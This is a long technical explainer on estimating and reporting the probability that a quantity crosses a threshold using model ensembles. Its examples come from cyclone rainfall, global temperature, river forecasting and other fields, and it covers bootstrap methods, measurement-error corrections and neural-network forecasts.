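# Reporting the probability of crossing a threshold from an ensemble of models, with structural and measurement uncertainty

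## What a threshold-crossing probability states

An ensemble is a set of forecasts of one quantity, from different models or from one model run several times. Weather services, hydrologists and climate scientists use ensembles to state how likely a quantity is to pass a threshold, a value fixed in advance whose crossing matters for a decision. The threshold may be a river level at which a town floods, an amount of warming that governments have agreed to stay below, or a level of ability at which an AI developer has promised extra safeguards. A sound probability must account for possible disagreement among the models and for error in each model's estimate.

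Cyclone Arnab, which struck the coast of Andhra Pradesh in south-eastern India on 28 October 2026, is a simple example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced 51 forecasts of the storm by running its model from slightly different starting conditions. According to NDTV Profit (2026), this ensemble gave a 73% probability that the grid point nearest the city of Visakhapatnam would receive at least 115.6 mm of rain in 24 hours, the amount from which the India Meteorological Department classes rain as "very heavy". The article does not say how many forecasts passed this threshold, but 37 is a fairly safe inference. If every forecast had equal weight, 37 of 51 (72.5%) is the only count that rounds to 73%, since 36 would give 70.6% and 38 would give 74.5%.

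By contrast, a map that a private forecaster posted two days before landfall gave no probability. As NDTV Profit's *Cyclone Arnab* (2026) describes it, the map showed 353.9 for Visakhapatnam, apparently millimetres of accumulated rain. An official deciding whether to evacuate a low-lying district could learn from the map that one projection produced very heavy rain. From the ensemble, the official could also learn that roughly a quarter of the runs stayed below the threshold.

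### The basic terms

The exceedance probability of a quantity Y at a threshold T is the probability that Y is above T, written P(Y > T). At Visakhapatnam, Y is the 24-hour rainfall at the grid point and T is 115.6 mm. With equally weighted members, the simplest estimate is the share of them past the threshold:

P(Y > T) ≈ (members above T) / (all members) = 37 / 51 ≈ 0.73

Strictly, the ECMWF figure counts members at or above 115.6 mm. For a quantity that varies continuously, "above" and "at least" give the same probability. They can differ when values are rounded, because two years can then tie for the temperature record.

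The threshold-crossing probability comes from a predictive distribution, which is the probability distribution of Y after the forecaster has accounted for every included uncertainty. A percentile range is the interval between two percentiles of that distribution, and the 5–95% range leaves 5% of the probability on each side. For the 51 rainfall totals, this range runs roughly from the third-lowest to the third-highest.

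A range and an exceedance probability are different summaries of the same distribution. Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026) reports both for a forecast that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made in the summer of 2026. He put that year's global temperature at 1.50°C above the 1850–1900 average, with a range of 1.44 to 1.57°C, and gave it about a 32% chance of beating the record set in 2024. Since 1.50°C was the middle of his distribution, the chance of passing 1.5°C was about even. The chance of beating the record was lower because the record was slightly above 1.5°C. A reader who had only the range could only have guessed at these two probabilities.

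ECMWF's 51 members all come from one model. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, publishes a five-year temperature forecast that pools 250 model outputs from 13 institutes, as Asia Today's *2030년 전에 ‘역대 가장 더운 해’ 온다…내년이 유력* (2026) reports. The mix of models matters because of structural uncertainty, or doubt about which model form is right. Disagreement between models reveals part of this uncertainty, but not the part that comes from what the models have in common. Manmeet Singh and Sandeep Juneja of Ashoka University, whom NDTV Profit quotes on Arnab, point out that a model grid of roughly 25 km can smooth out local peaks in rainfall. Members that share such a grid share this fault, and adding more runs on the same grid would not correct it.

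Estimation error is the error in one model's estimate. Part of it is sampling error, which comes from having finite data, here a small sample of 51 of the runs the model could produce. If the runs behave like independent draws, the standard error of the 73% is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 51), or about 6 percentage points, so another 51 runs could easily have given 67% or 79%.

The rest is measurement error, the difference between recorded and true values. The WMO's global temperature figures include a margin for it. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나 [지금은 기후위기]*, lists them as 1.46°C for 2023, 1.55°C for 2024 and 1.43°C for 2025, each ±0.13°C.

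The same three figures show natural variability, the randomness in the outcome that would remain even if the model were exactly right. The annual value rose by 0.09°C and then fell by 0.12°C, while human-induced warming rose by only about 0.03°C a year, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). Much of the year-to-year variation comes from events such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that lifts single years above the trend.

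River forecasters face all of these uncertainties at once. *On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts* (2024) attributes uncertainty about streamflow mainly to the weather forecast and the chaotic atmosphere, and equally to models that represent the catchment too coarsely. It also includes measurement error as a source.

### The true value or the recorded one

Calculating the probability of crossing a threshold requires first defining what counts as a crossing. For example, people have announced several times that the 1.5°C limit of the 2015 Paris Agreement has been crossed, but they have meant different things by it.

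Even after a year is over, measurement uncertainty means we can only give a probability that its temperature crossed a threshold. WMO's figure for 2024 is 1.55°C, which is above the 1.5°C limit, but with a margin of 0.13°C the true value could lie anywhere from 1.42 to 1.68°C. If the margin is a 95% range and the error follows a normal curve, one standard deviation is 0.13 / 1.96, or 0.066°C. The recorded value is then about three quarters of a standard deviation above the limit, and the probability that the true temperature exceeded 1.5°C is about 77%. If the margin is instead one standard deviation, the probability is 65%. For 2025, at 1.43°C, the same two interpretations of the margin give 15% and 30%.

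The margin depends on who compiles the temperature series. Berkeley Earth, an independent non-profit with its own series, put 2025 at 1.44°C in its *Global Temperature Report for 2025*. That is almost exactly WMO's value, but Berkeley Earth's margin is 0.09°C.

For 2026, there is forecast uncertainty as well as measurement uncertainty. *欧盟机构：几乎可确定今年全球升温超1.5摄氏度* (张 and 张, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Copernicus Climate Change Service, the European Union's climate monitor, announced a probability above 99% that the year would exceed 1.5°C. Down To Earth's *World records hottest October in 2026* (2026) gives the service's estimate for the year as 1.56 to 1.61°C. That interval is far narrower than WMO's measurement margin, so the 99% must concern the value that Copernicus will record. If WMO's margin also applied to Copernicus's series, again as a 95% range, a reading in the middle of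 the interval would leave about a 10% chance that the true value was below 1.5°C, and "above 99%" would be much too confident as a claim about the planet's actual temperature.

Different institutions also record different values. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, gave 2026 a 67% chance of passing 2024 on the average of six temperature datasets. Three days later, Copernicus gave it a 20% chance in its own dataset. These forecasts need not conflict. Copernicus expected at least 1.56°C for 2026 but still thought a new record unlikely, so its figure for 2024, which 2026 would have to pass, must be higher than WMO's 1.55°C. In an earlier round of the same analysis as Hausfather's, *Current Super El Niño could make 2026 a record-breaking year for temperatures* (2026) reported chances from about two in three with NASA or Berkeley Earth data down to one in ten with a Japanese dataset.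 The datasets also differ on the first month of 2026 above 1.5°C, which was July, at 1.56°C, in Berkeley Earth's *July 2026 Temperature Update* (2026) and August in Copernicus's data.

The definition of an event therefore needs to name the data series. Choosing a comparison in which errors cancel also helps. An error in the 1850–1900 baseline shifts the warming calculated for every recent year by the same amount, so it can change whether 2024 exceeds 1.5°C but not whether 2024 was warmer than 2026.

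### On a date or within a period

A probability of crossing also needs a time. "The river will be above the flood mark at noon on Friday" and "the river will rise above the flood mark at some point before noon on Friday" are different events, and the second is at least as likely as the first. *On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts* observes that most methods for refining river forecasts treat a single set time, whereas a town waiting for a flood warning wants to know about the whole period. For water levels h₁ to hₖ at k successive times and a flood mark h*, the probability of at least one crossing is

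P(max(h₁, …, hₖ) > h*) = 1 − P(h₁ ≤ h*, …, hₖ ≤ h*)

The last term is the probability that the river stays at or below the mark at every step. The separate probabilities for each step are not enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how the river levels at different steps vary together.

The effect is large. Let a quantity have a 5% chance of being above its threshold in each of twelve months:

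| How the months are related | Chance of at least one crossing in the year |
|---|---|
| Fully dependent: all twelve cross or none does | 5% |
| Each quarter's three months cross together, quarters independent | 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% |
| All twelve independent | 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% |
| Crossings never coincide | 12 × 5% = 60% |

Twelve correct monthly forecasts are thus compatible with any yearly probability from 5% to 60%. River levels, temperatures and most other quantities of interest carry over from one month to the next, so the yearly probability usually lies between the values implied by full dependence and independence. A forecaster who assumes independence to simplify the calculation tends to overstate the risk for the period.

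Two figures in WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) allow a rough check on whether the forecast treats years as independent. The forecast, from May 2026, gave a 91% chance that at least one year in 2026–2030 would exceed 1.5°C and a 75% chance that the five-year mean would. If each year independently had a 50% chance of exceeding 1.5°C, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The 75% chance for the mean implies that the years are on average more likely than not to exceed 1.5°C, so under independence the chance of at least one would be above 97%. Because WMO's figure is lower, years above 1.5°C must tend to occur together in the forecast, provided that the errors are roughly symmetric and similar in size from year to year.

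If a forecaster repeats the calculation over the first day, the first two days, the first three and so on, the results give the probability that the first crossing has happened by the end of each period. An emergency service can then judge how long it has to act as well as whether the flood will come.

The period a forecast covers can also change from one edition to the next. According to Asia Today, WMO put the chance of at least one year above 1.5°C at 66% in its 2023 edition, 80% in 2024, 86% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Each edition looks five years ahead from its own date, so these are probabilities of four different events. Hausfather's estimate of the chance of a record in 2026, by contrast, rose from 26.6% in June to 67% in November, and that rise reflects new information about the same event.

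### A single reading or a long average

WMO explains that the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C and 2°C levels refer to long-term warming, typically assessed over 20 years, and that single years above them do not put the agreement's goals out of reach. Shorter averages vary more, so they cross any given level sooner. In May, WMO put the chance of any single year to 2030 exceeding 2°C at less than 1%. enikos.gr's *Copernicus* (2026) reports that every day from 18 to 24 November that year was more than 2°C above the global 1850–1900 level for the same date. This is not evidence against WMO's forecast, because the forecast concerns whole years.

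| Averaging period | Warming above 1850–1900 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each day, 18–24 November 2026 | above 2°C | enikos.gr |
| October 2026 | 1.75°C | Down To Earth |
| January–September 2026 | 1.47 ± 0.13°C | 정 |
| 2025 | 1.43 ± 0.13°C | 정 |
| 2024 | 1.55 ± 0.13°C | 정 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.26°C (1.13 to 1.36°C) | *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* |

The value for 2026 covers only the nine months to September, so it misses the latest effects of El Niño, according to WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). The last three months would have to average more than about 1.59°C for the full year to pass 1.5°C in WMO's series. Copernicus's October value was well above that, so a second recorded year over 1.5°C looks likely in WMO's data too. The ten-year average remains below 1.5°C even at the top of its range.

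A 20-year mean centred on 2026 will not be complete until about 2036, so anyone who states it today is forecasting half of it. An alternative is to estimate the human-induced part of the warming, which excludes most of the year-to-year variation. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* puts this at 1.37°C in 2025, rising at 0.27°C per decade with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. At a constant rate, it would reach 1.5°C in about 2030, or between 2028 and 2032 across the range of rates, not counting any error in the 1.37°C. Other researchers train neural networks to forecast such dates. With either method, the long-run crossing comes years after the first single year above 1.5°C.

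### Under which conditions

Every exceedance probability is conditional on inputs or assumptions. The river forecasts in *On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts* depend on the starting water level, the state of the catchment and a rainfall forecast. For part of the analysis, the paper also assumes that the weather is known or that the weather ensemble is perfectly calibrated. A flood probability calculated under either assumption does not account for the chance that the rainfall ensemble is wrong.

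To drop a condition, a forecaster has to give each possible scenario s a probability and average over them:

P(Y > T) = Σ P(Y > T | s) × P(s)

Suppose a river has a 60% chance of flooding if a storm stalls over the catchment and a 10% chance if it moves on, and the storm has a 30% chance of stalling. The overall probability of a flood is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10%, or 25%. A headline that quoted the 60% without its condition would report more than twice the overall probability. The private forecaster's warning about Arnab was also conditional, since the 300 mm of rain depended on the cyclone slowing down as it neared land.

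For global temperature, scenarios differ mainly in future emissions. These hardly mattered to the 2026 result with two months of the year left, but they matter a great deal for 2060, and few people would claim to know the probability of each path governments might take. Climate scientists therefore often give a separate exceedance probability for each emissions scenario and let readers weight the scenarios themselves. This is reasonable as long as each probability is reported with its scenario.

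The same details determine what an AI developer's safety threshold means, and they fit into one sentence. For example, Copernicus's forecast is the probability, given observations to the end of October 2026, that the 2026 annual mean in Copernicus's own series will be more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average.

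## Estimating the error within each model

A model that returns a single number for Friday's river level cannot give the probability of a flood. The forecaster has to put a distribution around the number, wide enough to cover both estimation error and natural variability. If the two are independent, their variances add:

SD of the predictive distribution = √(standard error² + SD of natural variability²)

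Suppose a model forecasts a river level of 4.0 m with a standard error of 0.3 m, and natural variability has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.4 m. The predictive distribution then has an SD of 0.5 m. A flood mark at 4.5 m is one SD above the centre, so if the distribution is normal, the exceedance probability is about 16%. The scatter of past river levels around the model's fitted values gives a reasonable estimate of natural variability. The standard error is harder to estimate, and measurement error can distort both estimates.

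### Standard errors and the bootstrap

A standard error is the SD that an estimate would have if someone could collect the same kind of data many times. For a proportion p from n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gave about 6 percentage points for the 51 rainfall forecasts of Cyclone Arnab. The textbook 95% interval, or Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

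This interval works badly for proportions near 0 or 1, where many exceedance probabilities lie. If none of 51 runs passes a threshold, the formula gives 0% with no error, as if a crossing were impossible. For the same runs, the Wilson interval, which in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data, is 0% to 7%.

Most forecasts have no such simple formula. The bootstrap replaces it with computation:

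1. From n observations, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Refit the model to this resample and record its forecast.
3. Repeat the first two steps a thousand times or more.
4. Take the SD of the recorded forecasts as the standard error, and their middle 95% as a 95% interval.

To get an exceedance probability, the forecaster adds a random draw of natural variability to each recorded forecast and calculates the share of results above the threshold.

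The basic bootstrap also fails near 0 and 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated small tests of text classifiers whose true success rate was 95%. With ten cases per test, the bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 38% of the time, and the Wald intervals 40%. All ten cases succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. When they do, every resample also consists of ten successes, so the interval shrinks to a point at 100% and misses the true rate. Adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling raised the coverage to 95% or more.

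### Data that come in groups

The procedure above treats the observations as independent, but they often are not. Suppose an AI system takes a test with ten groups of four tasks and attempts each task five times, for 200 attempts in total. Its success rates in the ten groups are 95, 90, 85, 75, 65, 55, 45, 40, 30 and 20%, which average 60%.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
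| 200 independent attempts | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |
| Ten group averages | 8.3 points | 41% to 79% |

The second row is the right one if the ten groups represent a wider range of tasks. Another ten groups could easily have been harder or easier, and the first calculation ignores this variation. Its whole interval is above 50%, although the data are compatible with a lower success rate. When the groups are of equal size, analysing their averages is mathematically equivalent to fitting a multilevel model (McNabb and Murayama, 2021, *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*).

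The ratio of the correct variance to the naive one is the design effect. For groups of m observations it is approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example the design effect is 5.7, so the 200 attempts hold about as much information as 35 independent ones.

Group averages are enough to estimate the error in a simple success rate. For a fitted curve or a forecast, we can use the hierarchical bootstrap. In the example, we would build each resample by drawing ten groups with replacement, then four tasks from each of those groups, then five attempts from each of those tasks. If a group of easy tasks is drawn three times, it adds many successes at once, so the results vary more between resamples than they would if we drew attempts individually.

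The levels to resample should match how the data were sampled. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) gives the example of students in schools. Researchers who picked schools at random and observed every student should resample only the schools, while those who sampled students within a fixed set of schools should resample only the students. *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) likewise recommends keeping countries fixed and resampling the people within them.

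Simulations show that ignoring groups can cause large errors. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, simulated recordings of neurons from 1,000 subjects and split the subjects into two sets with no real difference between them. A test that ignored which subject each neuron came from should have reported a false difference 5% of the time, but did so 46% of the time with ten neurons per subject and almost 96% with 3,000. With the hierarchical bootstrap, the rate stayed close to 5%. In Anglin's simulations, with about 30 texts from each person, intervals that ignored which person wrote each text contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

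Adding observations from the same groups therefore helps less than adding groups. For a fixed total of 400 texts and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with fifty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, applies the same reasoning to 670 generated answers from 52 prompts. Where the individual judgments were no longer available to resample, it calculates the interval as if there were 52 observations. The interval is then about 3.6 times as wide as it would be with 670 observations, which is probably too cautious because several answers to one prompt hold more information than one answer.

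The hierarchical bootstrap can make standard errors too large or too small. When Saravanan and colleagues applied it to independent data, its standard errors were about 1.4 times too large. This is close to √2, as one would expect, because differences between group averages already include the noise of the individual observations, and resampling within groups adds that noise again. For this reason, Anglin prefers to resample only the people when each has written about three texts. With very few groups, the standard errors are too small. With only one group, Saravanan and colleagues found as many false positives as with the naive test, because a single group gives no information about differences between groups.

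### Noise that shifts the estimate

Measurement error can shift an estimate as well as widen its interval, and the effect depends on which variable contains the error. In a model that predicts river level from rainfall, random errors in the recorded river levels add scatter but leave the fitted slope correct on average, while random errors in the recorded rainfall make it too flat.

To see why, take the days with the highest recorded rainfall. On some of them that much rain fell, while on others less fell and an error pushed the reading up. The river responded to the true rainfall, so its average level on these days is lower than the recorded rainfall would imply. On the days with the lowest readings the reverse happens, and the fitted line tilts towards the horizontal. For a straight line with one explanatory variable,

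fitted slope = true slope × Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(error))

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) gives a medical example. Among pregnant women, a single blood-pressure reading 10 mmHg higher was associated with a 1.18 μmol/L higher level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function. The fraction in the formula, estimated from repeated readings of the same women, was about 0.6. Dividing the slope by that fraction, a method known as regression calibration, raised it to 2.04 after adjustment for age. The correction removed the shift but made the 95% interval much wider, raising its upper end from 2.23 to 4.23.

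A flattened slope matters most when the forecaster extrapolates. For rain heavier than any on record, for example, the predicted flood will be too low. A trend fitted against calendar dates usually avoids this problem because the dates are exact. Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026) simulated common biological models in *Does Timing Matter?* and found that most estimates were robust even to errors in timing, but that the estimated swings in oscillating systems were consistently too small. A forecaster who used such estimates to predict peaks above a threshold would underestimate the risk.

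All this concerns classical error, where readings scatter around the true value. Sherlock and colleagues distinguish it from Berkson error, where true values scatter around the recorded one. Berkson error arises, for example, when a study assigns all workers at an asbestos site the typical exposure for their years of service. In a straight-line model, Berkson error adds scatter but does not flatten the slope, so a correction meant for classical error would make the slope too steep.

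Classical error also exaggerates extreme readings. In the base case of Nab and Groenwold's simulation, true blood pressure averages 120 mmHg with a variance of 50, and measurement error has a variance of 30. If both are normally distributed, about 0.2% of true values lie above 140 mmHg, but 1.3% of readings do. Women with a reading of 140 have a true value of 132.5 on average, because only 50/80 of a reading's distance from the mean reflects a difference in true blood pressure. The same applies to the highest of many flood readings or the best of many test scores. This exaggeration doesn't matter when the event is defined by the recorded value, as in Copernicus's forecast of the 2026 temperature.

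### How SIMEX works

Regression calibration needs a formula for the flattening, and many models have none. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which *Measurement errors in control risk regression* credits to Cook and Stefanski, only requires that the analyst can simulate the error. The analyst adds more noise to the explanatory variable, typically with a variance of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times that of the original error, and refits the model about 100 times at each level. The analyst then averages the estimates at each level, fits a curve through the averages, and extends it back to the point where there would be no measurement error.

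The formula for a straight line shows what to expect when the true slope is 1 and the original error flattens it to 0.6:

| Total error variance, as a multiple of the original | Slope |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 (the data as recorded) | 0.60 |
| 0, by extending a straight line | 0.71 |
| 0, by extending a quadratic curve | 0.85 |
| 0, true value | 1.00 |

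The answer depends on the curve, and *Estimation of the average treatment effect with variable selection and measurement error* notes that analysts usually do not know its exact form. In this example, both common choices correct too little. Nab and Groenwold saw the same on real data, where SIMEX gave a slope of 1.67 for the blood-pressure example and regression calibration gave 2.04. In their simulations, where the true slope was known, SIMEX had a median bias of −19% and its 95% intervals had a median coverage of 85%. Regression calibration had almost no bias and 95% coverage.

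A direct correction therefore looks like the better default where one is available, though it can be unstable. *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, a genetics paper, found SIMEX more reliable than dividing by an estimated fraction, because that estimate was sometimes close to zero. Both methods also require the size of the error. The analyst can estimate it from repeated measurements, but without them has to assume a value and should try several. To carry the uncertainty into the forecast, the analyst can repeat the correction in every bootstrap resample.

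### Errors that all the models share

If ten models have independent errors, averaging them cancels most of the error. An error common to all ten remains in full. For M models, each with an independent error of SD σᵢ and a shared error of SD σₛ,

SD of the error in the average = √(σₛ² + σᵢ²/M)

If each model has an independent error of 0.10°C and all the models share an error of 0.05°C, the total error is 0.11°C for one model, 0.059°C for the mean of ten and 0.050°C for the mean of 250. The design effect applies here too, with the models as members of one group. The shared error makes up a fifth of each model's error variance, so the mean of any number of these models has at least as much error as the mean of five models whose errors are the same size but fully independent.

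Models often share errors because they share data. Temperature models fitted to the same series share any error in its 1850–1900 baseline, and a badly placed gauge biases every flood model that relies on it. The bootstrap cannot reveal these errors because every resample contains them. The forecaster needs outside evidence of their size, such as a comparison with a second instrument.

A simulation should draw the shared error once per run and add the same value to every model, but draw the independent errors separately. If it draws the shared error afresh for each model, the error averages out in the simulation but not in reality.

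### Classifying the crossing or forecasting the whole distribution

A forecaster can also train a model to give the exceedance probability directly, instead of forecasting the whole distribution and calculating the probability above the threshold. The training data are past cases labelled 1 if the quantity crossed the threshold and 0 if it did not, and the model returns the probability of a 1.

A neural network can do either, with a change only to its output and its training objective. For classification, a function at the end squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1. For a distribution, the network has one output for each parameter, such as the mean and SD of a normal distribution, and a function such as the exponential keeps the SD positive. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise

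−(1/N) Σ ln f(yᵢ; parametersᵢ)

where f is the density that the forecast distribution assigned to the value that occurred. A distribution that is too narrow does badly whenever the outcome falls far outside it, and one that is too wide does badly on ordinary days.

Rainfall needs a distribution with three parameters: the chance of any rain, and the centre and spread of a lognormal distribution for the amount if it rains. Suppose the network's outputs for one hour imply a 40% chance of rain, a median amount of 2 mm if it rains, and a spread of 1 on the logarithmic scale. The chance of more than 10 mm is then 0.4 × P(Z > ln 5), where Z is a standard normal variable, or about 2%. The same outputs give the probability of exceeding any other threshold.

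*Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compares the two approaches. A classifier discards information because a wind just below the threshold and a calm day get the same label, and this loss matters more as crossings become rarer. For a simple case in which the inputs shift the mean of a normal distribution with known spread, the paper derives the ratio of the distribution method's squared error in the estimated probability to that of classification. This ratio shrinks in proportion to p ln(1/p), where p is the event's overall frequency, so it falls by a factor of almost seven between 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 events.

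They tested the theory on artificial data by training a small classifier and an otherwise identical distribution network on 30 separate sets of 65,536 cases. At a frequency of 1 in 1,000, each classifier had only about 65 crossings to learn from. The distribution network distinguished crossings from non-crossings better at every frequency tested, and the difference was larger for the rarest crossings.

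The practical test used forecasts one to six hours ahead for weather stations in south-eastern France from 2016 to 2018. There were 278 stations for wind and 268 for hourly rain. The table gives the results at six hours. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen crossing a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-crossing. The log score is a penalty for assigning low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

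| Event and frequency | AUC, classifier | AUC, distribution | Log score, classifier | Log score, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 5% | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.111 |
| Wind, 0.5% | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Rain, about 4% | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Rain, about 0.4% | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

For the rarest rainfall at six hours, the classifier did worse than always forecasting the long-run frequency, while the distribution network still did better. The scores combine test days with the validation days used to decide when to stop training, so they may slightly overstate how well both methods perform, but Baggio and Muzy report the same ranking on each set.

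The advantage depends on the family of distributions, and Baggio and Muzy warn that an unsuitable one could remove it altogether. Three families gave similar results for rain, though the Weibull, a skewed distribution often used for wind and waves, did slightly worse. The networks also treat the six hours separately, so their outputs cannot give the probability of at least one crossing within the period.

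Earlier work on waves supports the same conclusion, but gives weaker evidence about the probabilities themselves. Cerqueira and Torgo (2022), in *Exceedance Probability Forecasting via Regression*, used hourly data from a buoy near Halifax, Canada, to forecast whether wave height would exceed its 99th percentile, about 3.2 m, one to 24 hours later. They made a point forecast of wave height, placed a Weibull distribution at that value and calculated the probability above the threshold. With a neural network, a random forest or a mixed ensemble, this method had a higher AUC than three classifiers. It also did better than using the share of ensemble members above the threshold. With a simple linear model, it did worse than the classifiers.

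AUC, however, depends only on how a method ranks the cases, and under this method a higher point forecast never gives a lower probability. The result is good evidence that regression ranked dangerous hours better than classification, but it does not show that waves passed the threshold in 20% of the hours given a 20% chance. There are two reasons to doubt that they did. Cerqueira and Torgo fitted the Weibull's shape and scale to the wave heights in the training data, so its width reflects how much wave heights vary over the years, not how far the forecasts miss. In its standard form, the Weibull's location is also its lowest possible value, which would make every wave at least as high as its forecast. Fitting a distribution to past forecast errors would avoid both problems.

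Even a well-chosen output distribution mainly describes how the outcome varies around the forecast. It does not include sampling error in the network's weights, so Baggio and Muzy used 30 training sets to measure that error on artificial data. A forecaster with one set of records can approximate it by retraining the network on bootstrap resamples and averaging the exceedance probabilities. The resamples should consist of whole days or longer spells of weather, because neighbouring hours are not independent. Each of the weather networks took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor, so 30 retrainings would take less than 60 hours.

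## Choosing and weighting the models

Retraining a network on bootstrap resamples shows how much its forecast depends on the particular records in the training data. Every copy has the same input variables, layers and family of output distributions, so comparing the copies doesn't show whether another kind of model would give a different forecast. To represent structural uncertainty, an ensemble has to vary which processes the models include and which equations describe them, but many ensembles vary only other things.

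### What an ensemble varies

| What differs between members | Uncertainty it samples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: one model run several times | Natural variability | Faults in the parameters and equations, which all the runs share |
| Parameters: one model with different values for numbers that measurements do not settle, such as how fast ice falls out of clouds | Doubt about those numbers, within ranges the modeller chose | Processes that the equations leave out |
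| Random start of training: one network design trained several times on the same data (a deep ensemble) | Doubt about the network's weights | Faults in the data and the design |
| Form: models with different equations | Part of the structural uncertainty | Faults common to all the models |

ECMWF's forecasts of Cyclone Arnab differed in their starting points, while WMO's five-year forecast varies both the starting point and the form of the model. Running each model several times lets the forecaster separate the two effects. With R runs per model,

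variance between model averages = structural variance + natural variance / R

Suppose single years vary with an SD of 0.15°C and the models' ten-run averages have an SD of 0.20°C. The structural SD is then √(0.20² − 0.15²/10), or 0.19°C. With one run per model, the observed spread would be about 0.25°C, and nobody could tell from it how much was structural.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017). A network starts training with random weights and receives its examples in random order, so two networks of the same design can fit the data equally well and still end up with different weights. Their forecasts usually agree for familiar inputs and diverge for inputs unlike the training data. If network k gives a normal distribution with mean μₖ and SD σₖ, the variance of the combined forecast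 is

average of σₖ² + variance of the μₖ

The spread within each network's forecast is mostly natural variability, and the spread between networks reflects uncertainty about their fitted weights. If five networks each forecast a crossing year with an SD of 5.5 years, and their central years have an SD of 1.5 years, the combined SD is 5.7 years. Using fifty networks would give a more precise estimate of the spread between them, but that spread would not measure the error from a process missing from the training data.

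### A forecast of when warming reaches 1.5°C

In *Data-driven predictions of the time remaining until critical global warming thresholds*, Diffenbaugh and Barnes (2023) used neural networks to predict how many years remained until warming reached 1.5°C and 2°C. Their study shows how structural disagreement can enter a neural network's forecast.

The training data came from CMIP6, an international archive of climate simulations. For each of three emissions scenarios, Diffenbaugh and Barnes took ten runs of every climate model that had at least ten. They averaged each model's ten runs and noted the year the average crossed the threshold. Each training example paired a map of one year's temperatures in one run with the number of years until that model's average crossed the threshold. The maps had 10,368 grid points and showed differences from the local 1951–1980 average.

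The researchers trained a separate network for each threshold and scenario. Each network output the mean and SD of a normal distribution for the years remaining until the threshold is crossed. The researchers used no observations in training, then gave the trained networks observed temperature maps for 1980 to 2021, mainly from Berkeley Earth.

To test the method on past warming, they trained networks for a threshold of 1.1°C, roughly the level of warming at the time. From the 2021 map, the network for the high-emissions scenario predicted a crossing in 2022, with a range of 2017 to 2027. Its estimate of the years remaining had also fallen by almost exactly one each year over the previous 15 years, as a correct forecast should. Diffenbaugh called this the "acid test" in an announcement by Stanford University (2023). The network's one large error came after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in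 1991, when the volcanic cooling raised its estimate of the time remaining by about ten years. The estimate recovered by about 1995.

The table gives the forecasts from the 2021 map. Each range extends one standard deviation either side of the central forecast, so about a third of the probability lies outside it. The chance of reaching 1.5°C by 2030 is calculated from a normal distribution.

| Emissions scenario | Year of 1.5°C | Chance of 1.5°C by 2030 | Year of 2°C |
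|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2035 (2030–2040) | 16% | 2050 (2043–2058) |
| Intermediate | 2033 (2028–2039) | 29% | 2049 (2043–2055) |
| Low | 2033 (2026–2041) | 34% | 2054 (2044–2065) |

Oddly, the low-emissions scenario has the highest chance of an early crossing. This may be partly because the high scenario includes more of the air pollution that cools the planet. The networks were also trained on different climate models. Only four of the models with ten runs in the high scenario had ten in the low one, and Diffenbaugh and Barnes name the smaller training set as a likely cause of the low scenario's wider range.

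Disagreement between climate models enters these forecasts through the SD. In the high scenario, the models reach 1.5°C in anywhere from 2011 to 2038. Their maps look similar when they get there, however, so much of the disagreement concerns how far warming has already gone, and the observed map settles most of that. What remains is that models with similar maps can take different times to reach the threshold. For years remaining Y, map x and climate model m,

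Var(Y | x) = average over m of Var(Y | x, m) + variance over m of E(Y | x, m)

The first term is natural variability and the second is disagreement between models. The network learns only their total. An ideal network would also weight each climate model by how likely it was to produce the observed map, so models that resemble the real climate would count for more even though every model has ten runs.

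Each range comes from a single network, so it leaves out uncertainty about that network's weights. Diffenbaugh and Barnes retrained the network from other random starts and found consistent results, but they did not add the differences to the range. They also repeated the forecasts with four observational datasets. Three agreed, and one was a clear outlier.

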